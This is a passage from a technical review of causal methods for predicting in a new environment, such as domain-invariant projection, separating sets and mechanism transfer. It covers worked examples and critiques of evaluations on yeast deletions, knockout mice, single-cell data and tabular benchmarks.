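The empty set has little practical use, though, because using it means predicting the source average for every case. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) gives an example of how much accuracy this loses. The outcome has variance 0.2 and raises two of three predictors, each of which also has noise of variance 0.1. The third predictor is unrelated to the outcome. The source environment adds 1 to all three predictors, and the target environment subtracts 1 from them.

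Predicting the average gives an error of 0.20 in the target. The source regression has an error of 2.60, because the predictors fall in the target and it wrongly predicts that the outcome falls too. The best linear prediction would have an error of 0.04, so predicting from a separating set leaves much of the information in the predictors unused.

*Domain-invariant projection* recovers most of it without any target outcomes. Its simplest version considers only linear formulas whose average prediction is the same in the source and the target, and chooses the one with the lowest source error. Here the shift moves all three predictors equally, so their weights must add up to zero. The method gives each of the two effects a weight of 0.29 and the unrelated variable a weight of −0.57. The unrelated variable measures the shift, so subtracting it cancels the shift in the other two. The target error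 is 0.086.

If a few labelled target cases are available, the analyst can use them to improve the result further. Ha and Chen work through another example with three predictors, in which domain-invariant projection gives coefficients of 0.17, 0.22 and 0.26 and the best target coefficients are all 0.25. The difference between the two sets is a multiple of (7, 3, −1). The analyst can find this direction from the unlabelled data and needs the labelled cases only to determine how far to move the coefficients along it.

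### Which methods suit which causal structures

Requiring equal average predictions helps only under some causal structures. The table gives the target errors in three examples from Chen and Bühlmann, including the one just described. All the interventions are shifts in averages. "Causes only" means predicting from the outcome's structural equation, which gives a constant prediction when no predictor is a cause.

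| Causal structure | Source regression | Causes only | Domain-invariant projection | Best linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors include the causes of Y; Y not shifted | 0.20 | 0.20 | 16.33 | 0.20 |
| Predictors include effects of Y; Y not shifted | 2.60 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Predictors are effects of Y; Y also shifted | 0.20 | 1.20 | 4.07 | 0.04 |

In the first example, the causes of Y are lower in the target, which lowers the average of Y from 2 to −2. Domain-invariant projection must give the same average prediction in both environments, so its predictions there are too high by 4 on average, which adds 16 to the error. The source regression needs no adjustment. Ha and Chen explain that when the predictors are causes, unlabelled target data show how the predictors are distributed but contain no information about how the outcome depends on them.

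The third example resembles case C. The average of Y falls by 2, and domain-invariant projection again keeps the average prediction constant, which adds 4 to the error. The source regression has a much smaller error because the effects of Y reflect most of the change.

For the second structure, Chen and Bühlmann prove that the error of domain-invariant projection does not depend on the size of the shift, whereas the source regression's error grows with the square of that size. The projection's error is also the same in the source and the target, so an analyst with several source environments can apply the method to each and keep the version with the lowest source error. The guarantee requires the method to match a feature of the distribution that the intervention changes. If an intervention changes only the variances, the averages are already equal, and matching them does nothing.

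Shifts in Y are harder to handle because, as with the mice, unlabelled target data cannot distinguish them from shifts in the effects of Y. Methods therefore need a further assumption, such as that some combination of the effects always has the same relation to Y. With several labelled source environments, an analyst can look for a combination whose distribution given Y is the same in all of them. This combination will also be stable in the target if the source interventions leave at least one direction of the predictors undisturbed and the target intervention does not disturb any direction that they left undisturbed. A prediction that uses only the stable combination is safer but discards the other effects.

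*Conditional invariant residual matching*, which Chen and Bühlmann propose, uses the stable combination as a stand-in for Y. It subtracts the part of the change in the predictors that Y seems to explain, then applies domain-invariant projection to what remains. This greatly reduces the error caused by a shift in Y. If the predictors in use can explain four fifths of the variance of Y, a shift of size s adds s² to the error of domain-invariant projection but only s²/25 to the error of the new method.

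Neither method works reliably when the predictors include both causes and effects. In a fourth example from Chen and Bühlmann, X1 determines Y exactly in the target, and Y has two effects. The source environments include shifts in Y, but the target does not. Predicting Y from X1 gives no error, and an ordinary regression on the pooled sources gives an error of 0.10. Domain-invariant projection gives an error of about 4, and conditional invariant residual matching gives an error of 1.00, because both also counteract a real change in the cause.

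An analyst who knows which variables are causes and which are effects can avoid this problem by regressing Y and its effects on the causes, applying one of the methods to the residuals, and then adding back the prediction from the causes. For the mice, the residuals are those of Y and X3 after the regression on X1. In case A, the residual of X3 is 3 higher in the target. Because X3 is the only effect, the averages match only if its residual gets a weight of zero. The method therefore predicts from X1 alone, with an error of 1.00, and does the same in case C, with an error of 5.00. In case B, the averages already match, so the method keeps the source regression on both variables and the error stays at 1.91.

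Measuring more effects of Y would help in case A. If the laboratory measured another effect, with noise of variance 0.1, that the drug did not act on, the method would use it instead of X3 and reach an error of 0.09. With several effects, a single shift rules out only one direction, and the method can still use the rest for prediction.

### The assumptions side by side

The next table compares the original versions of the two main methods. D is the number of variables, including the outcome.

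| | Separating sets (Magliacane and colleagues) | Mechanism transfer (Teshima and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Target data needed | Predictors without outcomes | A few complete records |
| Hidden confounders | Allowed within the system | Not allowed |
| Interventions on predictors | Most kinds, including replaced equations, if source independences involving Y persist | Only changes in noise distributions |
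| Interventions on the outcome | No direct effect of C1 | Its noise distribution may change, but not its equation |
| What must be identifiable | That a particular set separates C1 from Y | The reduced form f, up to the labelling and scale of the noise terms |
| Source environments | One or more | At least 2D + 1 for the nonlinear method; one for linear equations with non-Gaussian noise |
| What the data can test | Independences in the source, and those without Y in the pooled data | Independence of the recovered target noise terms; accuracy on held-out target cases |
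| Too little information to identify it | Makes no prediction | Still generates records, possibly wrong ones |
| A false assumption | Possible silent error | Possible silent error, unless target cases reveal it |

The separating-set method has the advantage that it can decline to make a prediction, but this protects only against missing evidence. In case C, the evidence seems sufficient, but the assumption behind it is false. A few outcomes from the target would reveal the problem. With five labelled mice, the regression on X1 would have an average error of about 2, with a standard error of 0.45.

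Teshima and colleagues say that target data are usually too scarce to test their assumption, so the analyst has to rely on knowledge of the subject. But the analyst can partly test it by checking whether the recovered noise terms are independent, as the method requires. In case B, the recovered W has a correlation of −0.69 with each of the other noise terms. About fourteen labelled mice would be enough to detect either correlation four times out of five, but with five or six, the test would often miss it. Passing the test would not prove that f is correct, because a wrong function can also produce independent noise terms, as in the reversed linear system with Gaussian noise.

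They also suggest using cross-validation on the target cases to decide whether to fall back on a simpler method. This is better at catching large failures than small ones. In case B, the error is 1.11 for mechanism transfer and 1.00 for the separating set, and cross-validation on a handful of mice could not reliably show which was better. In the example where the equation for Y changed to Y = −X1 + V, the error was 5 instead of 1, which would be much easier to detect.

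Teshima and colleagues recommend the separating-set method for fields with many interventions, such as genomics, and their own method for observational data, such as health records and economic data. But they acknowledge that treatment policies often differ between hospitals, which can change the structural equations. They suggest looking for groups of hospitals that use the same treatment criteria, or local surveys from a district with uniform regulations.

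## Prediction across gene knockouts and other biological experiments

Teshima and colleagues recommend separating sets for genomics because of how experiments there typically work. Biologists measure the *expression* of thousands of genes, meaning how much RNA the cell copies from each one. They then disable a single gene, a step called a *knockout*, and measure all the genes again. Magliacane and colleagues argue that a knockout acts directly only on the expression of the gene it removes and leaves the other mechanisms in the cell unchanged. If so, their assumptions about the target are reasonable whenever the outcome is the expression of a gene other than the one knocked out, and the experimenter always knows which gene was knocked out.

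Knockouts also provide a way to check causal conclusions, which most causal studies lack. Oates, Kasza and Mukherjee (2018), in *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen*, attribute the long-standing scepticism about causal discovery algorithms to the difficulty of validating their output on the data at hand. They expected experiments, especially in biology, to settle how well such algorithms work.

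### Predicting the effects of yeast deletions

Peters and colleagues asked whether deleting one yeast gene would change the expression of another. They used a dataset that Kemmeren and colleagues published in 2014, which contains the expression of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary, or *wild-type*, yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. This tests whether invariant causal prediction finds causes, but not how accurately an invariant set predicts an outcome from other measurements in a new strain.

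Kemmeren and colleagues measured each deletion strain only once, and a single sample cannot show whether a regression has changed, so individual deletions cannot serve as separate environments. Peters and colleagues therefore compared just two environments, the wild-type samples and the pooled deletion strains. Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016) pooled the strains in the same way in a follow-up, *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, noting that pooling reduces statistical power but makes the analysis more robust to deletions that disturb many genes at once.

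In one example, the expression of the gene YMR321C varies more in the deletion strains than in wild-type yeast, so the empty set fails the invariance test. Given the expression of another gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so YPL273W is a candidate cause. To test predictions on unseen deletions, Peters and colleagues divided the deletions into three groups and predicted the effects of each group using only the other two and the wild-type samples. They also discarded every outcome gene for which no set of predictors fitted well.

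This left eight checkable predictions, and six were correct. A prediction counted as correct if deleting the supposed cause pushed the outcome into the highest or lowest 1% of its wild-type values, which happens for 9.2% of all pairs. Eight independent random guesses would do this well about once in 70,000 attempts. None of the four competing approaches, two based on causal graphs and two on correlations, got more than two of its top eight right. With a looser requirement for how well the model had to fit, the method made 21 predictions and 9 were correct, so its accuracy depended considerably on this setting.

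Meinshausen and colleagues used a stricter criterion, the *strong intervention effect*. Both the deleted gene and the outcome must have values outside the range seen in all the other samples, and only about 0.1% of pairs qualify. They repeated the analysis on random subsamples and ranked the pairs by how often the method selected them. The first four pairs all had strong effects, and seven of the first twenty did. Random guessing would be expected to find at most 0.03 such pairs among twenty. A later summary, *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), reports slightly different results, with seven correct among the first nine.

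Some of this success comes from the preselection step rather than from invariance. Versteeg and Mooij (2019), in *Boosting Local Causal Discovery in High-Dimensional Expression Data*, examined this step, which uses *boosting*, a regression method that builds up a prediction gradually and leaves out most genes. As a non-causal baseline, they counted as a cause every gene that boosting selected. This was surprisingly good at finding the first few hundred pairs, although invariant causal prediction was still better at the top of the ranking. Without preselection, a much simpler causal method that tests three independences at a time was no better than guessing under the stricter criteria. With it, the method performed almost as well as invariant causal prediction in less than a quarter of the computing time.

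### Which predictions could be checked

Long and Ha (2021), in *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models*, found a more serious problem with how the deleted genes were chosen. Kemmeren and colleagues selected the 1,479 genes because they already thought these genes regulated others, not at random. The prediction that gene A affects gene B can be checked only if A was deleted, so a method that predicts both A → B and B → A will often be tested only in the direction that biologists already considered likely.

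Invariant causal prediction often ranked both directions of a gene pair highly. When Long and Ha ran it, the first five checkable predictions were correct, and so were eight of the first ten. But the experimenters had deleted both genes in only one of those ten pairs. The top-ranked pair overall was YLL019C → YLL020C, and the third was the same pair reversed.

The invariance test should accept both causal directions between two genes whose expression is almost identical. Suppose Y = X + V, where V has variance 0.01, and X has variance 1 in wild-type yeast and 4 in the deletion strains. A regression of X on Y is not exactly invariant, but its residual variance differs by less than 1% between the two environments. With 160 wild-type samples and about 1,000 deletion strains, the standard error of that comparison is about 12%, which is too large to detect the difference.

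Long and Ha then scored only the 2.2 million pairs in which both genes had a deletion strain. Every method did much worse, and invariant causal prediction came last, behind the lasso and even a version of the lasso with randomly shuffled coefficients. The table summarises the three evaluations.

| Evaluation | What counts as an effect | Share of pairs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | Outcome in the extreme 1% at either end of wild-type values | 9.2% | 6 of 8 |
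| Meinshausen and colleagues | Both genes outside the range of all other samples | 0.1% | First 4, and 7 of 20 |
| Long and Ha, original scoring | Outcome outside the wild-type range | 6% | First 5, and 8 of 10 |
| Long and Ha, both genes deleted | The same | Not stated | No better than the lasso |

Long and Ha also simulated data of about the same size, with linear equations and no hidden confounders, which should suit the causal methods. When the causes of the outcome were as strong as its effects, the lasso ranked a true cause first in every run, and invariant causal prediction did so in about 30% of runs. When the effects were much stronger than the causes, the lasso never ranked a true cause first, and invariant causal prediction did no better than the shuffled lasso, partly because it usually reported no causes and they then gave it the shuffled ranking. The method is designed to report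 nothing when the evidence is weak, so the simulation shows that it lacked power, not that its guarantee failed. The simulated knockouts also never targeted a direct cause or direct effect of the outcome, and those are among the most informative interventions.

### Deletions that disturb neighbouring genes

Another reason for the method's success may be that many of the top-ranked pairs are genes close together on a chromosome. A yeast gene's systematic name gives its position, so YLL019C and YLL020C are next to each other on chromosome 12. Seven of the eight correct predictions in Long and Ha's top ten involve adjacent or nearly adjacent genes, while both incorrect predictions involve genes on different chromosomes. Three of the first four pairs in Meinshausen and colleagues' ranking are also neighbours.

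In at least two of these pairs, the "cause" and the "effect" share DNA. STRING, a protein database, lists YLL020C as a dubious gene that probably encodes no working protein and partly overlaps KNS1, which the Yeast Resource Center gives as another name for YLL019C. The *YGR151C* entry in SGD, the main database of yeast genes, describes YGR151C as a dubious gene that lies almost completely within YGR152C. Deleting YGR152C therefore removes most of YGR151C too. The prediction that one affects the other counts as correct under the scoring rule, but we learn nothing from it about how genes regulate each other.

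Such a deletion is a direct intervention on the outcome, which both invariant causal prediction and the separating-set method exclude. The overlap would also explain why the method ranks both directions highly, since measurements of two overlapping genes may mostly detect the same RNA. It also complicates Long and Ha's explanation. They suspect that most of the reversed predictions would have failed if tested, but deleting a dubious gene can damage the real gene it overlaps, according to *TheCellMap.org*. Their stricter scoring also removes any pair whose dubious gene nobody deleted, which could explain part of the drop in performance.

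Genes do not have to overlap for this to happen. Half of neighbouring yeast genes lie within 364 base pairs of each other, according to *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, so deleting one gene can disrupt the DNA that controls the next. Biologists usually replace the deleted gene with a *cassette*, a piece of DNA containing a drug-resistance gene that lets them find the altered cells. The cassette can also interfere with neighbouring genes. *A case of convergent-gene interference in the budding yeast knockout library* documents a cassette that reduced the RNA of an adjacent gene and made chromosomes unstable. *Bidirectional promoter activity from expression cassettes can drive off-target repression* describes cassettes that reduce how much protein the cell makes from a neighbour's RNA, an effect that could be missed by measuring only the amount of RNA.

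*Genomic Considerations for the Modification of Saccharomyces cerevisiae* estimates that 7% to 15% of deletions affect a neighbour's expression, which would be about 100 to 220 of the 1,479 deletions. These are few compared with the nine million pairs that can be checked, so the assumption of Magliacane and colleagues is still a good one for a randomly chosen outcome. But overlapping and adjacent genes can have very similar expression, which puts them at the top of the ranking. The few pairs that violate the assumption then determine whether the method looks successful. An analyst could avoid this by excluding pairs of neighbouring genes before scoring.

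Deletion strains can differ from wild-type yeast in other ways too. *From beer to breadboards* warns that some have acquired further mutations, including ones that compensate for the missing gene, or have an abnormal number of chromosomes. An extra chromosome changes the activity of many genes at once, possibly including the outcome. CRISPR, the editing tool used for many newer knockouts, can also cut DNA at unintended sites that resemble the intended one.

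Compensation does not always violate the assumptions. If a cell normally responds to the loss of one gene by increasing the activity of a related gene, the structural equations already include that response as an effect of the knockout. A compensating mutation is different because it changes another gene's equation. An analyst who has only the expression data may be unable to tell the two apart.

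### Predicting blood measurements in knockout mice

Magliacane and colleagues tested their method directly on predicting an outcome that is missing in the target. They used 16 blood measurements from the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, for 441 normal mice and about 10 mice with each of 13 single-gene knockouts. They constructed 1,000 tasks, each using three randomly chosen measurements from the normal mice and from mice with two of the knockouts. One of the two knockouts was the target, and the task was to predict one of its three measurements from the other two.

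The method made no prediction in 170 tasks. In the other 830, it was about as accurate as the baseline, which used the predictors with the lowest source error.

This null result shows that the method brought no general benefit with samples of this size. It is much weaker evidence about whether separating sets are useful, because the independence tests had so little data. With 441 normal mice and 10 mutants, a test at the 5% level detects a difference between the averages four times out of five only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. In the simulations described earlier, accuracy was low even with 100 records per environment.

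Weak tests can also make the two methods agree automatically. If no test detects any effect of the target knockout, nothing connects it to the outcome, so the solver does not reject the most accurate set of predictors, which is the set the baseline uses. Weak tests may also explain why the method abstained in only 17% of the mouse tasks, compared with 40% of the simulated ones, where the samples were much larger. The knockouts may also have changed these blood measurements so little that there was hardly any transfer bias to avoid.

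The 1,000 tasks are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the same 13 knockouts and fewer than 600 mice, so their results are far from independent. The comparison also leaves out the 170 abstentions, so we can't tell whether the baseline would have made large errors on those tasks.

The assumption about direct effects is also a problem in the mouse data. The argument that a knockout acts directly on only one variable applies when the expression of the knocked-out gene is among the measurements, which it is not here. Suppose the missing gene normally helps the bone marrow produce precursor cells, and a shortage of these cells lowers both the red and the white cell counts. If the laboratory measures only the two counts, the knockout has a direct effect on each of them, and no set of blood measurements separates it from the outcome. Each task included only three measurements,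 and choosing the outcome and the target knockout at random did not rule out direct effects, as the simulations had. A better test would need many more mice per knockout and some measurements of the steps between the knockout and the outcome.

### Drugs that act on proteins

Drugs are usually less precise than gene knockouts. Meinshausen and colleagues also analysed a well-known dataset on 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells. It has eight environments of 700 to 1,000 cells each, which differ in the chemicals the experimenters added. Meinshausen and colleagues treated each molecule in turn as the outcome, so some of the chemicals were bound to act on the outcome directly. They therefore compared the environments two at a time and combined the causes found in all 28 comparisons. The guarantee does not cover comparisons in which a chemical acted on the outcome.

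Meinshausen and colleagues found 15 causal links, with and without allowing for hidden confounders, and earlier research had reported 12 of them. The other three reverse the direction of known links, which could be a sign of errors or feedback. As they acknowledge, agreement with the literature is a weaker test than predicting the result of a new experiment.

Even a new experiment may not provide a clear test. *Predicting Causal Relationships from Biological Data* tried to validate predictions about immune cells with published data on 27 inhibitors. Most inhibitors affect more than their intended target, but rapamycin is highly specific and is known to reduce the active form of a protein called S6. Increasing doses of rapamycin did not reduce it in the published data, so the data could not be used to judge the new predictions.

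### Single-cell experiments

Newer experiments overcome a major limitation of the yeast data by providing many records for every knockout. Biologists can now disable different genes in different cells and measure expression in each cell separately. *CausalBench* (2022) used more than 400,000 such records to compare methods for finding which genes affect which others. Methods that used information about the interventions did not do better than methods that ignored it, and causal methods did not do better than non-causal ones. Both results contradict what the same kinds of methods achieve on simulated data. The organisers then held a public contest on the same problem, which Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023) describe in *The CausalBench challenge*.

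A shortage of data cannot easily explain these results, so the models may describe cells poorly. In *Intervention Generalization*, Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023) point out that genes and proteins influence one another in feedback loops over time, while most experiments record a single moment. They consider causal graphs without cycles at best a crude approximation of some of these systems.

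Feedback can break invariance even when no intervention acts directly on the outcome. Suppose Y = X + V and X = 0.5Y + U, where U and V are independent and each have variance 1. Solving the two equations gives X = 2U + V and Y = 2U + 2V, so a regression of Y on X has a slope of 1.2. If an intervention raises the variance of U to 4, the slope falls to 1.06, although the equation for Y hasn't changed. With enough data, invariant causal prediction would reject {X} and fail to identify X as a cause of Y. A knockout that fixes X at −3 also removes the feedback, so Y falls by 3 on average, whereas the original regression would predict a fall of 3.6.

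Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues propose a model that allows for feedback and hidden variables. It is meant for predicting combinations of knockouts that nobody has tried, of which there are far too many to test. The analyst has to specify which interventions act on the same part of the system. Suppose knockouts 1 and 2 share one part, knockouts 2 and 3 share another, and no part depends on both 1 and 3. Let p₁₂ be the distribution of the measurements when the experimenter applies knockouts 1 and 2 together, and so on. Then

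p₁₂₃ ∝ p₁₂ × p₂₃ / p₂.

For example, suppose the only measurement is whether a certain gene is active. If it is active in half the cells with knockout 2, in 80% with knockouts 1 and 2, and in 60% with knockouts 2 and 3, the odds are 1, 4 and 1.5. The predicted odds with all three knockouts are 4 × 1.5 / 1 = 6, so the gene should be active in 86% of cells. The prediction is wrong if knockouts 1 and 3 do interact, for instance because each gene can compensate for the loss of the other. Experiments that disable only one gene at a time contain no information about such interactions, and Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues warn that the predictions of a flexible model trained on them may only reflect its built-in assumptions. They tested their method on partly simulated data.

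### Estimating equations from knockout data

*Causal Dantzig* (2017) introduced a method for estimating the coefficients of a linear structural equation and applied it to the yeast deletions. The method allows hidden confounders, and assumes that interventions add something to the predictors without affecting the hidden variables or the outcome's equation. The average product of each predictor with the outcome's error term is then the same in every environment, so it cancels when one environment's averages are subtracted from another's. With one predictor X and outcome Y, the coefficient is the change in the average of XY between environments divided by the change in the average of X².

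The method treats a deletion as a negative shift in the gene's activity. Its first four predictions about yeast all corresponded to strong intervention effects. Under Long and Ha's stricter scoring, however, its advantage over the lasso rested on three correct predictions.

Treating a deletion as a shift is only an approximation, because a missing gene no longer responds to its causes. Suppose X = H + U and Y = X + H + V, where H is hidden and every noise term has variance 1. If an intervention subtracts 3 from X, the average of X² rises from 2 to 11 and that of XY from 3 to 12, so the estimate is 9/9 = 1, the correct value. If a deletion instead fixes X at −3, both averages become 9 and the estimate is 6/7, or 0.86, because the deletion also cuts the connection between X and H. The yeast analysis partly avoids this error by leaving out the strain that lacks the supposed cause.

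Mechanism transfer has the same difficulty because it requires every equation to hold in the target. A knockout that fixes a gene's activity resembles the earlier example in which an experimenter disconnected X3 from Y. The method keeps applying the old equation, so it still uses the disabled gene to predict the outcome. In the X3 example, this did little harm.

The size of the datasets is a bigger obstacle. The condition for the nonlinear version of mechanism transfer requires 2D + 1 source environments, or 12,341 for the 6,170 yeast genes. With only one record per strain, the target has only one combination of noise terms, which reproduces the original record. The method could work with a few genes and many cells per knockout. Causal-residual bootstrapping needs only one dataset, but when Gajewski and colleagues tried it on protein-signalling data, a generator that used no causal information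 did better.

The separating-set method has a similar problem of scale, because its original implementation handles about seven variables. Both methods also need data from the target. Most expression experiments measure every gene together, so an outcome is rarely the only thing missing. Biologists usually want to predict what would happen in a knockout that nobody has performed, so they have no target data at all. Invariant causal prediction and estimated structural equations can at least address that problem. The separating-set method suits a narrower set of problems, in which one measurement is much more expensive than the others and the laboratory has taken it for only some knockouts.

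## Prediction across hospitals, regions and economies

In a knockout experiment, the laboratory chooses which gene to disable. When the environments are hospitals, countries or time periods, nobody chooses how they differ, and their populations, policies and record-keeping usually all differ at once. Many of the variables that matter are missing from the records, and the outcome's own mechanism may differ too. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting which American households receive food stamps, which are government help with buying food. Each state has its own eligibility rules, so two households with identical records can get different decisions in different states, whichever household variables the model uses.

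Teshima and colleagues recommend mechanism transfer for medical data, reasoning that a disease may develop in the same way across regions and generations even though cultures and lifestyles change who gets it, but they tested the method on economic data.

### Gasoline consumption in eighteen countries

The data cover 18 OECD countries over 19 years. The outcome is gasoline consumption per car, and the predictors are income per head, the price of gasoline and cars per head, all as logarithms. Teshima and colleagues used each country in turn as the target. They drew six of its years at random as labelled target cases, tested on the remaining years, and repeated this with ten random splits. The other 17 countries were the sources, more than the nine that the identification condition requires for four variables.

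The table gives the average errors for eight of the countries. A value of 1 means the same error as a predictor trained on data from all the target country's other years.

| Target | Six target years alone | Mechanism transfer | Sources and target pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.98 | 1.60 | 12.28 |
| United Kingdom | 5.95 | 2.66 | 10.05 |
| Germany | 16.99 | 6.71 | 210.59 |
| Canada | 5.16 | 3.84 | 156.65 |
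| Denmark | 3.26 | 3.23 | 28.12 |
| Sweden | 6.44 | 5.47 | 2.02 |
| Netherlands | 3.75 | 3.87 | 0.99 |
| Ireland | 3.05 | 4.35 | 12.34 |

Mechanism transfer had a lower error than training on the six target years alone in 12 countries and a higher error in six. It cut the error by more than half in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, but raised it by 43% in Ireland and by 3% to 18% in the other five. It also avoided the enormous errors that pooling produced in Canada and Germany. Teshima and colleagues suggest that pooling already works in countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden, so estimating the structural equations is unnecessary there. They suspect that Ireland and Italy have different equations from the rest.

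The evidence is weaker than the largest gains suggest. A fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 18 tosses about 12% of the time. No country's difference reaches twice its standard error if the two methods' errors are treated as independent, although the differences would be more precise if both methods used the same splits.

Teshima and colleagues ignored the order of the years, which they considered acceptable for a proof of concept. As a result, about nine of the 13 test years, on average, fall between the earliest and latest training years, so the task is mostly filling gaps in a country's history rather than forecasting. Ignoring time may also violate the method's main assumption, because if income and car ownership both grow over the years, their noise terms are correlated in a model that leaves time out. Neighbouring years are also not independent. If the correlation between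 one year and the next is 0.9, 19 years provide less information about a country's average than two independent observations would. The 323 source records therefore provide little information for training an eight-layer neural network.

The choice of competitors also limits what we can learn from this test. Teshima and colleagues did not include the separating-set method of Magliacane and colleagues, so the experiment can't show which approach suits economic data better. Some of the methods they did include need more unlabelled target data than six years provide. They also left out regression with shared slopes and a separate intercept for each country, which economists routinely use for such data. Differences in the general level of consumption could explain much of why pooling failed in Canada and Germany, and six target years might be enough to correct for them without estimating any structural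 equations.

### Causal variables against all variables in sixteen tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran a much larger test of a simpler idea, that a predictor that uses only causes of the outcome should work better in a new environment. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset is divided into environments, such as groups of people of different races in the diabetes task.

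Nastl and Hardt chose the causes by hand, using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner. They labelled a variable *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The *arguably causal* set adds variables that may affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. For diabetes, the four causal variables are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise are arguably causal, because they affect the risk of diabetes but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are effects. The table shows how much the sets differ in size.

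| Task | All variables | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Lead in children's blood | 7 | 6 | 5 |

For each set, they trained several kinds of boosted trees and neural networks, along with methods designed for changing environments. They tuned each method on source data alone and then measured its accuracy on new cases from the source and target environments. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

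Models using all the variables were the most accurate in both source and target environments in all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical error. The arguably causal set came second and the causal set last. In seven tasks, models using only the causal variables did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in the target with all the variables than with the causal set, so a smaller drop could not make up for the causal set's lower accuracy there. The causal set had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where its models predicted the most common answer. The drops with all the variables and with the arguably causal set were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

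However, the size of this drop is a poor measure of invariance. Suppose a model predicts "no" for everyone, and the correct answer is "no" for 80% of people in the source and 70% in the target. Its accuracy falls by ten percentage points even if the outcome depends on its causes in the same way in both places. Accuracy in the target is a more useful result, and it was lower with the causal variables.

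Nastl and Hardt also identified effects of the outcome in five tasks, and adding them to the causal or arguably causal set raised accuracy in the target in all five. This surprised them, because models trained on the effects alone were no better than a constant prediction in the source, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the target.

Methods that learn from the data what to rely on did no better than ordinary models trained on variables hand-picked as arguably causal. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never improved on those models in the eight tasks with enough source environments. Invariant causal prediction selected any variables as causes in only one of six tasks, and these predicted about as well as the hand-picked ones. It is not surprising that it usually selected none. With 100,000 people in each of two environments, a 5% test usually detects a difference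 in average residuals of little more than a hundredth of a standard deviation, so even sets that are invariant for practical purposes can fail.

Mistakes in choosing the causes probably do not explain the results. Nastl and Hardt repeated the analysis after removing single variables from the causal set and adding single variables to the arguably causal one, and also tried 500 random subsets for each task. A subset significantly outperformed the full set only in the ASSISTments task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Removing the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, from the model's inputs raised accuracy in the target. That skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, so this exception does not support causal prediction. Including a cause can reduce accuracy in the target if its effect varies, for instance because one school has taught rounding and another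 has not.

The experiment tests a rule of thumb better than it tests the theory behind invariant prediction. The theory requires that the predictors include all the direct causes of the outcome, that there is no harmful hidden confounding, and that the equation for the outcome stays the same across environments. Four variables cannot include all the causes of a person's income. Nastl and Hardt agree that their results do not contradict the theory. They conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data, and that proponents of causal methods now need to produce real datasets on which the methods succeed. Their comparison did not include separating sets or mechanism transfer.

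### Why the extra variables helped

Nastl and Hardt suggest one explanation. If environments differ only in how common each type of person is, and those differences depend on the predictors and not on the outcome (covariate shift given all the variables), then the best classifier in one environment is the best in all of them. Dropping any variable would then lose information without making the predictions more stable.

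Another explanation is that the records omit some of the causes and other variables act as proxies for them. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* illustrates this with an outcome Y = A + B + V, where the data include B and X = A − B + W, but not A. X has no effect on Y but carries information about A. A, B, V and W are independent, each with variance 1. The best prediction from B alone is B, and the best from both variables is 1.5B + 0.5X. The table gives the errors of these fixed formulas under different changes in the target environment.

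| Predictors | No change | A rises by 3 | X alone rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the observed cause | 2.00 | 11.00 | 2.00 |
| B and the proxy X | 1.50 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

In hospitals, a laboratory measurement is often a proxy for a physiological state that nobody observes directly. Using such a proxy to predict outcomes in a new hospital helps if the hidden state changes, for example because patients are sicker, but hurts if the proxy itself changes, for example because the machine is calibrated differently.

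The paper's method tries to tell such situations apart. It learns from many labelled source environments how features of the unlabelled data, such as variances and correlations, indicate whether a proxy is reliable, and includes or drops the proxy in each new environment accordingly. This cannot always work, because B and X have exactly the same joint distribution in the table's last two columns, so no summary of the unlabelled data could show whether to use X. The method improved on fixed sets of variables in two applications, but the gains in predicting income from census data were small.

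Reddy and colleagues give a related explanation in which a hidden confounder has a different distribution in each environment. Suppose U is a hidden condition that is the same for everyone in a region, with variance 4 across regions. Let X = U + W and Y = X − 3U + V, where W has variance 1. Within every region, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But regions with a high U have a high X and a low Y, so a regression on the pooled data gives a slope of −1.4. With many people per region, each region's average X is almost exactly U, so adding it as a second predictor recovers Y = X − 3U. The regression can then predict Y in a new region without any outcomes from there. A search for a relation between individual X and Y that is the same everywhere would not find this relation, because it leaves out the regional average.

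Their theory implies that predicting well under such shifts requires using relationships specific to each environment, and that proxies for the confounder help further. They also report that hidden confounding is common in real tabular benchmarks. This is hard to confirm, because a change in how the outcome is determined can alter the observed data in the same way. For example, different eligibility rules for food stamps would affect the data much like a hidden difference between households would.

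The shifts may also have been too small for causal predictors to predict better. Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection cites an argument by Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their environments leave the useful non-causal correlations intact. An example from Kostin and colleagues illustrates how large a shift would have to be. A cancer has two observed causes and two symptoms, all the noise terms have variance 1, and the mechanism of one symptom shifts by t in the target environment. A regression on all four variables has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, compared with 1 for the two causes alone, so the causes predict better only if t exceeds about 2.4 standard deviations of the symptom's noise. Adding the undisturbed symptom to the causes reduces the error to 1/2, which is lower than the error of the four-variable regression once t exceeds about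 1.2, but it is hard to know in advance which symptom will be undisturbed.

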